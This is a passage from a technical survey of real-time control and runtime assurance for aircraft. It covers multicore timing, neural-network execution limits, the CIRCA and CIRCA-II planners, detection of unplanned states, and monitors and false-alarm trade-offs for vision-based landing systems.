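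On a multicore processor, giving each program its own time window does not guarantee that it will finish in time, because a program on another core can still slow its access to memory. EASA therefore considers time partitioning robust only if no partition exceeds its allotted time, whatever the other cores are doing. A manufacturer that demonstrates robust partitioning of both time and resources may determine each program's worst-case execution time separately. Otherwise, it must confirm each program's timing with all the software running, except for programs for which it shows that it has dealt with the interference.

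Fixed windows waste time because a partition rarely needs all of its cautiously chosen allowance. Mixed-criticality scheduling tries to use the surplus by giving each critical task two values of C. Suppose attitude control has never taken more than 4 ms in tests, but static analysis cannot rule out 6 ms. The scheduler normally plans for 4 ms and runs all three tasks. If attitude control runs longer than that, the scheduler suspends replanning, and the remaining two tasks then have longest response times of 6 and 28 ms. A full analysis must also cover the moment when the scheduler switches to the larger value.

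Suspending a task works well when the task is nonessential, such as recording data for maintenance. It is more doubtful for replanning, because an emergency that makes the control software run unusually long might also require a new path.

### Timing learned components

A neural network's running time can be easier to predict than that of many conventional programs, because the common types perform the same multiplications and additions whatever the input. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) used this property in a network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off. They set a time limit of 1 ms, gave every loop a fixed length and replaced slow exponential functions with simple upper and lower limits. They found the network fast enough on two existing avionics processors, but left the calculation of its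 worst-case execution time, which must allow for the effects of caches and other cores, to a full certification programme.

With one setting in the experiments, the compiler, which translates the program for the processor, combined multiplication and addition into a single instruction. This changed the rounding, so the output no longer matched the trained network's exactly.

Larger networks need more computing power. Graphics processors can supply it, but their timing is unpredictable because of how they execute programs and share memory (*MultiVic*, 2025). *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the aviation industry is not yet ready to install dedicated accelerators. Its method instead divides a network among the cores of an ordinary processor, following a timetable computed before flight. Static analysis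 gives a worst-case time for each piece. The paper adds a margin for interference between the cores but does not study that interference in detail, so the guarantee depends on whether the margin is large enough.

Some small networks run far faster than they need to. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports average run times of 33 and 57 microseconds for two collision-avoidance networks on a graphics processor. The system needs an answer only once a second, so even a run a thousand times slower than average would finish in time.

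A fast network can still be late if the scheduler gives other programs the processor time it needs. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (2026) found that a reactor-control network running 1,000 times a second missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines in a test where it shared a core with four other busy programs. Giving the network real-time priority fixed the problem.

Networks that interpret camera images have much less time to spare. In *Hardware- and Vision-in-the-Loop Validation of Deep Monocular Pose Estimation*, Wickramasuriya, Yu and colleagues (2026) timed a network that estimates a small drone's position relative to a ship from a single image. On the drone's computer, each estimate took 0.18 seconds on average when the network ran alone and 0.21 seconds when it ran alongside the flight controller. Running four copies on staggered images raised the rate from 4.7 to 10 estimates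 a second, but each estimate was then 0.40 seconds old on average. These averages don't bound the worst case, and the hardware's speed also varied with temperature. In one setup, the rate fell from 8.7 to 8.55 estimates a second over two hours.

The drone still flew steadily, because its stability did not depend on prompt estimates from the network. Motion sensors supplied data 200 times a second, and a filter used the data to track the drone's position between estimates. When a late estimate arrived, the filter corrected the position it had recorded when the image was taken, then replayed the motion data from that moment to the present. In test flights, the researchers imposed delays of about 0.55 seconds in total, and the drone stayed within 9 centimetres of its intended path on average. They flew it indoors, one metre above the floor, over 7.5 metres, using computer-generated views of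 a ship. A faster aircraft in gusty air would tolerate less delay, since errors in the motion data accumulate until the next correction.

### Letting a planner run late

Designers can treat a planner in a similar way. Searching for a new route may take milliseconds or minutes, depending on the weather, the traffic and the damage to the aircraft, and a guaranteed limit on the search time may be too long to be useful. The planner can instead run in whatever time the control tasks leave, while the aircraft continues on its old path. The controller adopts a new plan only when it is complete. Some search algorithms quickly find a rough plan and then improve it, so that a plan is available if time runs out.

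Running in the processor's spare time slows the planner. If it gets 30 ms in every 100, a search that needs two seconds of computing takes nearly seven. This delay is harmless during a cruise in clear air, but for the cargo aeroplane that lost an engine at a hundred metres, the old plan is safe for less than five seconds. In that case, the design works only if a faster task with a guaranteed response time can lower the nose and hold the speed while the search continues.

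### On time but wrong

A guarantee that a controller will answer in time does not ensure that the answer is correct. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five small neural networks with the tables they are meant to replace in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of cases where the tables called for no manoeuvre, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of cases where the tables called for a turn. Some of the disagreements may be mild, since a weak left turn in place of a strong one counts as a mismatch.

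The filter on Qantas 72 was also on time when it accepted the false reading that put the aircraft into a dive.

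## How can a planner keep the aircraft out of known failure states?

Scheduling theory takes a list of tasks and deadlines as given. An engineer must first decide, for example, that the controller needs a collision check and that the check must run every 50 ms rather than every 500. In the early 1990s, David Musliner, Edmund Durfee and Kang Shin at the University of Michigan built the Cooperative Intelligent Real-time Control Architecture (CIRCA) to make such decisions in software. CIRCA works out which reactions keep a machine away from failure and how soon each must happen, then checks that the processor can meet those deadlines.

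*World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans* (Musliner, Durfee and Shin, 1995) describes CIRCA, a system that separates planning from execution. One part searches for plans with no time limit, while another runs the current plan on a fixed timetable.

Musliner and colleagues tried CIRCA on a simulated robot arm that packs parts from a conveyor belt into a box. One entry in the arm's plan, which they call a test-action pair, tests whether the gripper holds a rectangular part and, if so, places the part in the box. The test takes at most 0.2 seconds and the action at most 2.5 seconds. CIRCA calculated that this pair must run at least every 11.2 seconds, or the arm might still be busy when the next part arrives.

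The original CIRCA assumed that a running plan could keep the machine safe for as long as the planner needed to find the next one. This assumption does not hold for an aircraft in flight, so Atkins changed the design for automated flight. The new version, CIRCA-II, builds its main plans while the aircraft is parked at the gate.

### From a graph of states to a timetable

CIRCA describes a state by a short list of features, such as altitude (high or low) and traffic (present or absent). One state changes to another through either an action by the controller or a temporal transition, which the controller does not choose. For example, a downdraught may push the aircraft lower, another aircraft may appear, or the aircraft may reach its next navigation point as time passes. Some temporal transitions end in a failure state, such as a crash.

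The planner builds its plan as follows:

1. It takes a starting state, finds every temporal transition that could occur there, and adds the resulting states to a list for examination.
2. If one of those transitions leads to failure, it picks an action that takes the aircraft somewhere else, with a deadline early enough that the action always comes first. This is called preempting the failure. Where no failure threatens, it may pick an action that brings the aircraft closer to its destination, or none.
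3. It repeats this for every state the aircraft could reach. If it finds a failure that no action can preempt in time, it backtracks and changes an earlier choice.
4. It turns each chosen action into a test-action pair, with as few sensor checks as will separate the states that need the action from those that don't.
5. A scheduler arranges the pairs that prevent failures in a repeating timetable, assuming that every test and action takes its worst-case time. Pairs that only help the aircraft reach its destination run in whatever time is left.
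6. If no timetable fits, the planner backtracks again and tries other actions.

The plan has to be a repeating loop because nobody can predict the order of events. The planner also has to allow for the delay between checks.

When its search ran out of alternatives, the original CIRCA could not produce a compromise plan. It reported failure, and a person had to edit the problem, for example by deleting one of the possible failures from the model.

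### Adding probabilities

Atkins wanted the planner to make that compromise itself, by a stated rule. CIRCA-II therefore gives each temporal transition a rate function r(h), the chance that the transition occurs in time step h if it has not already occurred. For a coin flipped once a second, the rate of changing from heads to tails is 0.5 in every step. The rate for hitting another aircraft is zero while that aircraft is far away, then rises as it approaches.

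Actions need rates too, because they compete with the temporal transitions. Suppose the timetable ensures that an action happens within D steps. The aircraft may enter the state at any point in the cycle, so Atkins treats all D steps as equally likely, which gives

r(h) = 1 / (D − h)

This rises to 1 in the last step, when the action must happen if it hasn't yet. The planner then combines all the transitions that could occur in a state:

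N(h) = Π (1 − r_j(h))

p_i(h) = (1 − N(h)) × r_i(h) / Σ r_j(h)

S(h + 1) = S(h) × N(h), with S(0) = 1

P_i = Σ S(h) × p_i(h)

N is the chance that no transition occurs in step h. The second line divides the remaining probability among the transitions in proportion to their rates. S is the chance that the aircraft is still in the state when step h begins. P_i, the sum over all steps, is the chance that the aircraft eventually leaves by transition i.

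A failure counts as preempted if its P stays below a user-chosen threshold. For each state that needs the action, the planner finds the largest D that keeps P below this threshold. It then subtracts the action's worst-case execution time from the smallest of these D values and sends the result to the scheduler as the action's deadline.

### The altitude example

Atkins works through a small example by hand, in which an aircraft flies at high altitude from one navigation point to the next. It cannot arrive in the first five time steps, and its arrival rates in the next five are 0.20, 0.25, 0.33, 0.50 and 1. In each step of the leg, it has a 0.05 chance of losing altitude. The formulas give a 67 per cent chance that it arrives without losing altitude and a 33 per cent chance that it loses altitude first.

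Once the aircraft is low, it cannot crash for five steps. After that, the crash rates are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.20. The planner selects a climb, which returns the aircraft to the high state. If the climb always happens within five steps, the chance of a crash is zero. The aircraft may sink and climb several times, but it must eventually arrive, so the planner raises the probability of arrival from 67 to 100 per cent.

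The thesis also gives the risk for slower reactions:

| Steps within which the climb happens (D) | Chance of a crash each time the aircraft gets low |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.0% |
| 7 | 3.2% |
| 8 | 6.9% |
| 9 | 12.3% |
| 10 | 18.7% |

D can be 7 with a threshold of 5 per cent and 10 with a threshold of 20 per cent. At D = 10, the climb needs half as much processor time as at D = 5. If the test and the climb command together take up to one step, the deadlines for D = 5, 7 and 10 are 4, 6 and 9 steps. The risks in the table are somewhat higher than those the thesis's formulas give for these rates (about 13 per cent for D = 10), so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

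The threshold applies to each visit to a state, and a flight may include many visits. At D = 7, the aircraft has a 33 per cent chance of getting low and, once low, a 3.2 per cent chance of crashing. If it climbs successfully, it may sink again. Overall, about one leg in 64 would end in a crash.

These numbers are illustrative, but they show how little the threshold can help with the most common dangers. To approach the airliner limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, the designer would have to set the threshold so close to zero that D returns to 5, the value the original CIRCA would give without probabilities. Probabilities help more when the dangerous state is itself very unlikely, because the planner may then be able to leave it out.

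### When the timetable is too full

CIRCA-II uses a second threshold for this purpose. When a plan doesn't fit, the planner can remove every state whose probability is below the threshold, along with the reactions that only those states need. Atkins tested this on a simulated flight with five tasks that prevent failures:

| Task | Worst-case time | Longest allowed gap between runs | Probability |
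|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 2,150 | 45,000 | 1.0 |
| Avoid tornado | 4,150 | 9,000 | 0.057 |
| Avoid traffic | 2,150 | 20,000 | 0.943 |
| Correct course | 5,325 | 90,000 | 0.9 |
| Resume heading | 2,150 | 45,000 | 0.89 |

Together the tasks would use only 72 per cent of the processor's time. But this scheduler could not interrupt a running task, and a tornado check followed by a course correction takes 9,475 time units, so the next tornado check would be late. The scheduler's output was a recommended removal threshold of 0.057. At that threshold the planner dropped every state containing a tornado, and the other four tasks fitted easily into the schedule.

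The thesis describes the tornado as very unlikely, though 5.7 per cent is an enormous risk by aviation standards. The risk was also avoidable, because all five tasks would have fit if the scheduler could have paused the course correction and finished it later. The plan lost its protection against tornadoes because of how the scheduler worked, not because the processor was too slow.

Later versions of CIRCA-II drop states only as a last resort. When a plan needs more resources than are available, the software first identifies a task that uses a lot of them, and the planner looks for a less demanding action that preempts the same failure.

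### Plans for a lost processor

The planner can also prepare for faults in the controller's own computers. In *Planning and Resource Allocation for Hard Real-time, Fault-Tolerant Plan Execution* (2001), Atkins, Abdelzaher and colleagues gave CIRCA-II a list of hardware faults and had it find a plan for each that would run on the hardware that still worked.

One example is an aircraft with two processors and one communication channel. In the normal plan, it avoids collisions and holds its trajectory, which takes 92 per cent of the two processors' capacity. The only listed fault is the loss of one processor.

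| Plan | Tasks | Load on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Avoid collisions, hold trajectory | 183% |
| First revision | Hold trajectory, declare emergency, follow radar vectors | 133% |
| Second revision | Declare emergency, follow radar vectors | 67% |

To choose a task to replace, the software calculates what would happen if each one were removed. It divides the value of the remaining tasks by the load they put on the busiest resource, and picks the task whose removal gives the highest ratio. All tasks had equal value in this example, so it picked collision avoidance, which had the heaviest load. The planner needed a substitute for that task, because a collision is a failure that some action has to preempt. It found one, which was to declare an emergency so that air traffic control moves other aircraft out of the way. In the second round, the planner replaced trajectory holding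 with course instructions from the ground.

The software stores both plans before the flight, each with its own timetable. When a processor fails, the controller would broadcast the fault's number, and the surviving processor would look up the matching timetable. No search takes place in the air, so the designers can put a limit on how long the switch takes.

The reduced plan fits because people on the ground take over much of the work. Air traffic control can move other aircraft out of the way, but it cannot remove terrain from the flight path. Both remaining tasks depend on the communication channel, whose load rises from 33 to 58 per cent, yet the fault list did not include failure of that channel. The study also assumed that the stabilisation software had its own fault-tolerant computers. It produced plans and timetables worked out on paper and in software, and in 1999 Atkins was still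 building the system that would run them on several processors.

### What the guarantee covers

A finished CIRCA-II plan guarantees that, each time the aircraft enters a state the planner kept, the chance of moving from there to a modelled failure is below the chosen threshold. The guarantee holds only if real dangers develop no faster than the model allows and no task exceeds its worst-case time.

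The guarantee also depends on the sensors. Atkins assumes that the controller can correctly determine every feature in the model, even if doing so takes time, and that an action never causes harm when used in the right state. A CIRCA plan that relied on the 737 MAX's one faulty sensor would also have pushed the nose down, even if it met every deadline. A designer could add sensor failure to the model, but the controller would then need another measurement to tell a false reading from a true one. Musliner and Krebsbach (1996) acknowledged in *Planning for Murphy's Law* that CIRCA had no method yet for situations in which the controller cannot tell two states apart.

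The original planner was more cautious than CIRCA-II about actions that go wrong. In its model, one action can have several possible outcomes, such as a gripper lifting a part or dropping it, and the planner must make every outcome safe.

### Too many states

A model with ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 possible states, and one with 30 has more than a billion. CIRCA examines only the states that the aircraft could reach from its starting point under the actions chosen so far. This helps a lot when few things can go wrong at once, but the planner may still have to try an enormous number of combinations of actions before it finds one that fits the timetable. Atkins and colleagues noted in the 1999 version of their fault-tolerance paper that the problem remains NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

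The usual alternative, a Markov decision process, finds the best action for every state when outcomes are uncertain. Atkins argued that it would need a far larger model, because it would treat the same climb with ten different deadlines as ten different actions and would have to include recent history in each state. CIRCA-II produces a plan that is good enough but not necessarily the best. The comparison rests on reasoning about model size, and the thesis reports no experiment comparing two working planners.

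How the aircraft reached a state matters because some dangers continue from one state to the next. Suppose an aircraft with traffic ahead sinks too low, then climbs. It is back in its earlier state, high with traffic ahead, but the traffic is now closer. A planner that reset the elapsed time in each state would allow too long for the turn to avoid the traffic. CIRCA-II carries the elapsed time forward as a weighted average over the ways the aircraft could have reached the state. Atkins found that this approximation could miss a valid plan when two such dangers overlapped in a loop of states, as the ground and the traffic do here.

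*Hard Real-time Mode Logic Synthesis for Hybrid Control* (Goldman, Pelican and Musliner, 1999) used a model checker in CIRCA's planner to reason about time. The model checker keeps a separate clock for each process and explores the combinations of states and clock readings that could occur. It either finds a route to failure or shows that the model contains none. This solves the restarted-clock problem but does not reduce the number of states, and tracking the clocks adds computation. Musliner and Krebsbach hoped to shrink the problem by leaving out details whose omission could not make an unsafe plan look safe, but in 1996 they were still developing the method.

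### Real aircraft move continuously

Altitude varies continuously, but the planner divides it into bands. If "low" covers everything from 60 to 100 metres, an aircraft at the top of the band that sinks at 5 metres per second has 20 seconds before it hits the ground, while one at the bottom that sinks at 10 metres per second has six. To be safe, the designer must give the planner the six-second figure for the whole band. The planner then schedules a quick reaction even where a slow one would do, which takes up room in the timetable and may leave too little for some other protection. Narrower bands reduce this waste but increase the number of states.

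Hy-CIRCA, a 2016 version described by Goldman, Bryce and colleagues in *A Hybrid Architecture for Correct-by-Construction Hybrid Planning and Control*, deals with the motion directly. It first makes a rough plan without the detailed physics, then refines it in stages, so that it runs the demanding calculations on one candidate plan instead of every possible one. It combines CIRCA's planner with dReal, a program that determines whether any set of numbers can satisfy a group of equations and inequalities, including nonlinear ones. In the altitude example, dReal would check whether any combination of starting height, sink rate and reaction time in the allowed ranges lets the aircraft reach the ground before the climb takes effect.

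dReal works to a numerical tolerance. If it finds no such combination, none exists. If it reports one, the danger may be real or may come from the tolerance, so its mistakes are on the safe side. The proof is still only as good as the equations of motion, and ice on the wings or a damaged tail would change those.

### Where do the probabilities come from?

Atkins did not have the resources to gather accurate statistics, so the rates in the thesis are illustrative. In *Building a Plan with Real-Time Execution Guarantees*, Atkins and Durfee (1996) called writing the rate functions "a daunting task". They also discussed relaxing a 100 per cent guarantee of safety to about 99.99 per cent, but such a figure means little if its inputs are guesses. CIRCA-II also treats transitions as independent unless the modeller specifies otherwise, so it would underestimate the chance that contaminated fuel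 stops both engines.

Musliner and Krebsbach propose planning without probabilities. They argue that the exact likelihood of a catastrophic failure doesn't matter, because any such failure is unacceptable, and that the planner should assume that anything bad that can happen will happen at the worst possible time. Their planner needs only the shortest time in which each danger can develop and the longest time each action can take.

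This is the better rule whenever the resulting plan fits the processor, because it relies on fewer numbers that could be wrong. It still requires some data, since somebody has to decide that an aircraft in the low state cannot crash within five steps, and an unusually strong downdraught might prove them wrong. The rule also doesn't help when the plan doesn't fit. A person must then remove a danger from the model and will presumably choose one that seems unlikely, which means judging its probability without calculating it. CIRCA-II at least records what it ignored and at what threshold, so that someone can review the decision before take-off.

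A reviewer would need to check the total probability of the dropped states as well as the threshold. The threshold limits each state's probability separately, so if the planner drops 200 states at 0.1 per cent each, the aircraft could have as much as a 20 per cent chance of entering one of them. The planner also ranks states by probability, not severity, so it would drop an unlikely state that leads to a crash within seconds before a slightly more likely one that leaves minutes to respond.

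CIRCA-II also has no upper limit on the removal threshold, so the planner keeps raising it until some plan fits, however much protection that plan has lost. Atkins suggested that a future version should be able to refuse to begin the flight if it would have to ignore too much. CIRCA-II does add tests to the timetable to detect the states it has dropped, but these tests also need processor time.

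## How can the aircraft tell that it is in a situation it was not prepared for?

CIRCA-II's tests for dropped states originate in *Detecting and Reacting to Unplanned-for World States* (Atkins, Durfee and Shin, 1996). The paper's premise is that a controller with limited sensors and computing power detects only what its tasks check for. If no task checks the landing gear on final approach, the software will not detect that the wheels are up, and the aircraft will continue descending to the runway.

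### Three kinds of unhandled state

Atkins and colleagues defined three classes of state that a running plan does not handle:

- A dead-end state is safe in the model, but the plan has no route from it to the goal. It is a dead end "by necessity" if no available action leads to the goal, and "by choice" if the planner simply did not pick one.
- A removed state is one that the planner dropped as improbable to make its plan fit the timetable.
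- An imminent-failure state is one that the planner believed the aircraft could not reach, and from which a single modelled event leads to a crash. An aircraft that gets there has shown that the model is wrong or incomplete, or that the planner ignored something. A removed state can also be an imminent-failure state.

The planner makes a list of states for each class. For dead ends, it follows the links from every state in the plan and lists the states that never lead to the goal. For removed states, it puts the improbable events back into the model and lists the new states that result. For imminent failures, it lists every state that meets the conditions under which a modelled crash can happen, then deletes those the plan already covers.

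Checking the sensors against these lists many times a minute would be slow, so the planner passes each list to ID3, a standard algorithm that builds decision trees from examples. ID3 receives the unhandled states as positive examples and states that the plan handles as negative ones. It splits the examples by the feature that best separates positive from negative, then splits each resulting group the same way until no group contains both. If the gear is down in every state the plan handles and up in every state on the list, the tree checks only the gear, one of the seven features that describe each state in the model.

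Building a single, seemingly simpler test for "any state not in the plan" could take far too long, because ID3 needs examples of states both in and outside the plan, which would mean listing every state that the model can express. Even the list of imminent-failure states can become very large, so in a later version of the paper, Atkins and Durfee (1997) hoped to use a random sample of it and accept a test that is sometimes wrong.

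### The landing-gear experiment

The researchers tried the tests on a simulated F-16 that flew a circuit around an airfield. In every run, the landing gear retracted without a command just after the aircraft began its final approach. The runs differed in what the model contained and in whether the planner built the extra tests.

| Run | Model lets the gear go up by itself | Model has an action to lower it | Extra tests | State detected | Result |
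|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Not applicable | No | None | Landed with the gear up and crashed |
| 2 | Yes | Not applicable | No | None | Flew straight ahead until the fuel ran out and crashed |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Dead end by necessity | Flew circuits until the fuel ran out and crashed |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Dead end by necessity | Gear locked down by itself during a circuit; landed safely |
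| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dead end by choice | Lowered the gear on another circuit; landed safely |
| 6 | Yes, with low probability | Yes, but slow | Yes | Removed | Lowered the gear on another circuit; landed safely |
| 7 | No | Yes | Yes | Imminent failure | Lowered the gear on another circuit; landed safely |

Run 7 is the most informative. As in run 1, the model included no event that could raise the gear. But it did include the fact that landing with the gear up is a crash, which was enough for the planner to build a test. The controller recovered without an explanation of why the gear had moved.

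Runs 3 and 4 differ only by luck. Runs 2 and 3 also show a weakness in the idea of a safe dead end, because the model treated level flight as safe and apparently did not account for fuel.

The demonstration was small, and each run was set up to produce a particular class of state. A second emergency, in which another aircraft was on a collision course, gave similar results. In every run the aircraft had enough height and distance for the planner to finish a new plan before touchdown. The researchers admitted that the reaction was only "coincidentally real-time".

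Their larger limit is that the planner can neither list nor test for states that the model has no features to describe, so Atkins and colleagues placed such states outside the scope of their work. The model had a feature for the gear, with the values "up" and "down", but none for a state such as the cargo aeroplane's partial loss of engine power.

### Comparing the flight with a prediction

A controller can still notice the weak engine by comparing the flight with a prediction. Suppose a model of the aircraft uses the throttle setting, weight and airspeed to predict a climb of 4 metres per second, but the instruments show 1. Engineers call the difference a residual. A large residual means something is wrong, but ice, a downdraught or a bad airspeed sensor could produce the same residual.

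Small residuals are always present, and many large ones do no harm. Doherty, Kvarnström and Heintz (2009), in *A temporal logic-based planning and execution monitoring framework for unmanned aircraft systems*, give the example of an aircraft that should be at 5 metres but measures 4.984, a difference that is no reason to abandon a mission. A more detailed model makes the problem worse because it makes more predictions that can be slightly wrong. Doherty and colleagues concluded that a person should usually decide which conditions matter enough to monitor.

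### Conditions written in advance

The same group built a monitor for such conditions and put it on an unmanned Yamaha helicopter 3.6 metres long. Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty (2008), in *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System*, describe the notation, a temporal logic, which adds "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic and lets an engineer attach time limits to them. For a helicopter that picks up a box with an electromagnet, one condition is

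◇[0, 5000] □[0, 1000] attached

This means that a period of at least 1,000 milliseconds in which the box stays attached must begin within the next 5,000 milliseconds, so a brief contact that fails does not count. Each time new sensor readings arrive, the monitor evaluates the part of the condition that they settle and keeps the rest for later. It reports a violation as soon as the condition can no longer become true.

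With noisy sensors, the engineer has to balance false alarms against late detection. If measured speed must always stay below a limit, one false high reading raises an alarm. The engineer can instead require at least one reading below the limit in every two seconds, but then a real overspeed goes unreported for two seconds, and a single false low reading hides it for longer. A stricter rule requires the speed to drop below the limit within two seconds and stay there for a while. The A330's filter had a similar weakness, and two spikes with the right timing passed through it.

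These monitors need little computing power. With readings every 100 milliseconds, 5 per cent of the helicopter's 1.4 GHz processor could check 75 copies of a fairly complicated condition, even in the worst case. Collecting and processing the sensor data was more likely to be the bottleneck.

Engineers have since put similar monitors on other aircraft. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) describes their use in electric aircraft from the German company Volocopter. Software translated the written conditions into a circuit on a configurable chip, and the conditions stayed much the same while the aircraft's hardware and software kept changing. At NASA's Langley Research Center, drones have flown with monitors that warn of a dangerous change of mode before it happens, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. According to *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended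 Experience Report)* (2026), the engineers had a proof that the monitors' code correctly translated the written conditions, but such a proof does not add any conditions that the engineers failed to write.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Written conditions work poorly for camera images, because no simple rule connects pixel brightness to the presence of a runway. A neural network can learn the connection from examples, but it may give a wrong answer with high confidence when an image is unlike those examples. Researchers have therefore built out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs that differ from the training data.

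An unfamiliar input is not the same as a wrong answer. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines the scope of a network f as the set of inputs that it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where Ω(x) is the true answer. Some unfamiliar images fall inside this set and some familiar ones fall outside it. The set also belongs to one particular network, so engineers who retrain the network have to check its monitor again.

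Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three monitors on a network that finds runways in synthetic images. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the normal approach path. The second checks whether four properties of the image, such as brightness and saturation, are within their range in the training data. The third checks whether values inside the network are within the range they had when the network's output was correct. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The first two columns of figures are percentages of all images, and the last column is calculated from them.

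| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Approach path | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Network's internal values | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they also rejected 41 per cent of all images, and the outputs they accepted were wrong nearly as often as before. The first two monitors did little better than rejecting images at random. The error rate was high partly because an output counted as correct only if the network's box and the true one shared at least 70 per cent of their combined area. The approach-path monitor also keeps the system inside its operational domain, whether or not the network would make a mistake outside it. Even so, Dario and colleagues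 consider that monitors which reject so many images are not ready for safety-critical use.

### A landing system that checks its own answer

A monitor can do better when it knows something about the correct answer. A runway's dimensions are on record, and Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, used them to check a network that works out an aircraft's position from a camera image. The method has four steps:

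1. The network locates the runway's four corners in the image and gives a standard deviation for each coordinate, a measure of how far off it expects to be.
2. A solver finds the aircraft position and attitude from which the real corners would best match those coordinates. It gives less weight to the uncertain ones.
3. The software calculates where the real corners should appear from that position and measures how far the network's corners are from them.
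4. If the differences are too large for the stated uncertainties, it rejects the whole estimate.

Training penalizes the network for errors that are large relative to its predicted uncertainty, and also for predicting high uncertainty. The second penalty prevents the network from scoring well by predicting high uncertainty for every input.

The test in step 4 comes from satellite navigation, where a receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can use the surplus to expose a faulty one. Here four corners give eight coordinates, while position and attitude have only six unknowns, so two measurements are left over. The software divides each difference r by its standard deviation σ and adds up the squares:

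s = Σ (r/σ)²

If the errors follow a normal distribution and the stated uncertainties are right, s follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom (after a correction for the fitting in step 2). For a sound estimate, the chance that s exceeds a threshold t is then e^(−t/2). Setting t to 13.8 gives one false rejection in 1,000 images.

The researchers used 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation from LARD, a public collection of runway images. They cropped each image around the runway beforehand, which another component would have to do in flight. Three versions of the network had mean errors of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50 pixels, compared with 1.46, 2.50 and 10.59 for the same networks with a conventional final stage. All of them processed between 30 and 60 images a second on a laptop.

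The network's uncertainty estimates were slightly too small, and the researchers suggested raising them by about 20 per cent. If true errors are 20 per cent larger than the network's estimates imply, the formula above gives about eight false rejections per 1,000 images at t = 13.8, instead of one.

The researchers tested the rejection step using an error the network had actually made, placing the far end of a runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fits such a distorted runway, so the differences are large. When they imposed the same error on every validation image, the resulting values of s were clearly separate from the normal ones. They show this in a graph but do not give a rejection rate. Because they tested only one large error, the results do not show how small an error the check can detect.

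The check can miss errors in which all four corners are wrong in the same direction, because the corners can still form a plausible runway seen from somewhere else, and s stays small. Better training would not remove this weakness. A network could make this mistake by picking the wrong one of two identical parallel runways. In a successor to the LARD collection, almost two-thirds of the images come from airports with parallel runways. For a follow-up study, the researchers painted a coloured square in the corner of those images to show which runway the network should find.

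EASA's guidance calls for monitoring a learned component's input, its output and its internal picture of the situation, and the third has had the least attention. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) broke the internal activity of a landing system's network into 512 recurring patterns. Some responded to runway edges and markings in images from all four sources in the collection, while others responded to the look of one source. Given one image with a runway and one without, a monitor that checked for only 34 of the patterns could tell which was which 96 per cent of the time. But an image with no runway is an easy case, and the study did not test the monitor on images where the runway is visible but the network misplaces it. With a typical camera and approach, an error of more than two pixels can put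 the aircraft's estimated position out by hundreds of metres.

### False alarms and rare events

Every one of these monitors has a threshold. Lowering it catches more real dangers and raises more false alarms, and the false alarms soon dominate when the danger is rare. If the danger is present on a fraction p of flights, the monitor catches a fraction d of those, and it raises a false alarm on a fraction f of the rest, then

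P(danger | alarm) = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose that a dangerous fault arises on one flight in 100,000 and always causes a crash unless the monitor catches it. Ten million flights then include 100 with the fault. The last two columns compare two responses to an alarm: landing immediately in a field, which ends in a crash once in 1,000 attempts, and climbing away to fly another circuit, which ends in a crash once in a million.

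| Threshold | Faults caught | False alarms per flight | Total false alarms | Crashes if the aircraft lands in a field | Crashes if it flies another circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 of 100 | 1% | 100,000 | 101 | 1 |
| Medium | 95 of 100 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 15 | 5 |
| High | 80 of 100 | 0.001% | 100 | 20 | 20 |

With the low threshold, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If the aircraft responds by landing in a field, the monitor that catches the most faults is slightly worse than no monitor, because the false alarms alone cause about 100 crashes. If the aircraft can fly another circuit instead, the same monitor is the best of the three. So designers can't choose a threshold until they know what the aircraft will do when the alarm sounds.

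Smoke detectors in cargo holds show the effect in service. A presentation at the International Fire & Cabin Safety Research Conference (2016) reported about 800 detector events and four fires, or one for every 200 warnings. The FAA had studied alarms on American aircraft from 1974 to 1999 and found a similar ratio in the last five years. Airlines keep the detectors anyway because an unnecessary landing is much less serious than a fire in the hold.

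False rejections are a bigger problem for a monitor that makes many decisions per flight. At 30 images a second, a three-minute approach contains 5,400 images. With one false rejection per 1,000 images, the landing check would reject about five sound estimates on every approach. To get a false rejection on only one approach in 1,000, t would have to rise from 13.8 to about 31, which would let larger position errors pass. That figure assumes that errors in successive images are independent, which they probably aren't. The controller could instead wait for several rejections in a row, but it would then react later.

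### Novelty that nobody tested

Critics object that a detector of unfamiliar inputs is only known to work on the kinds of unfamiliarity its designers tested. The runway experiment supports this objection. When Dario and colleagues added random noise to their images, the image-properties monitor let almost no errors through, but only by rejecting nearly every noisy image, whether the network had got it right or wrong. When they applied a medium-strength frosted-glass blur, the network's error rate almost doubled to 38.6 per cent, but the monitor still rejected only 19 per cent of the images, the same share as for clean ones.

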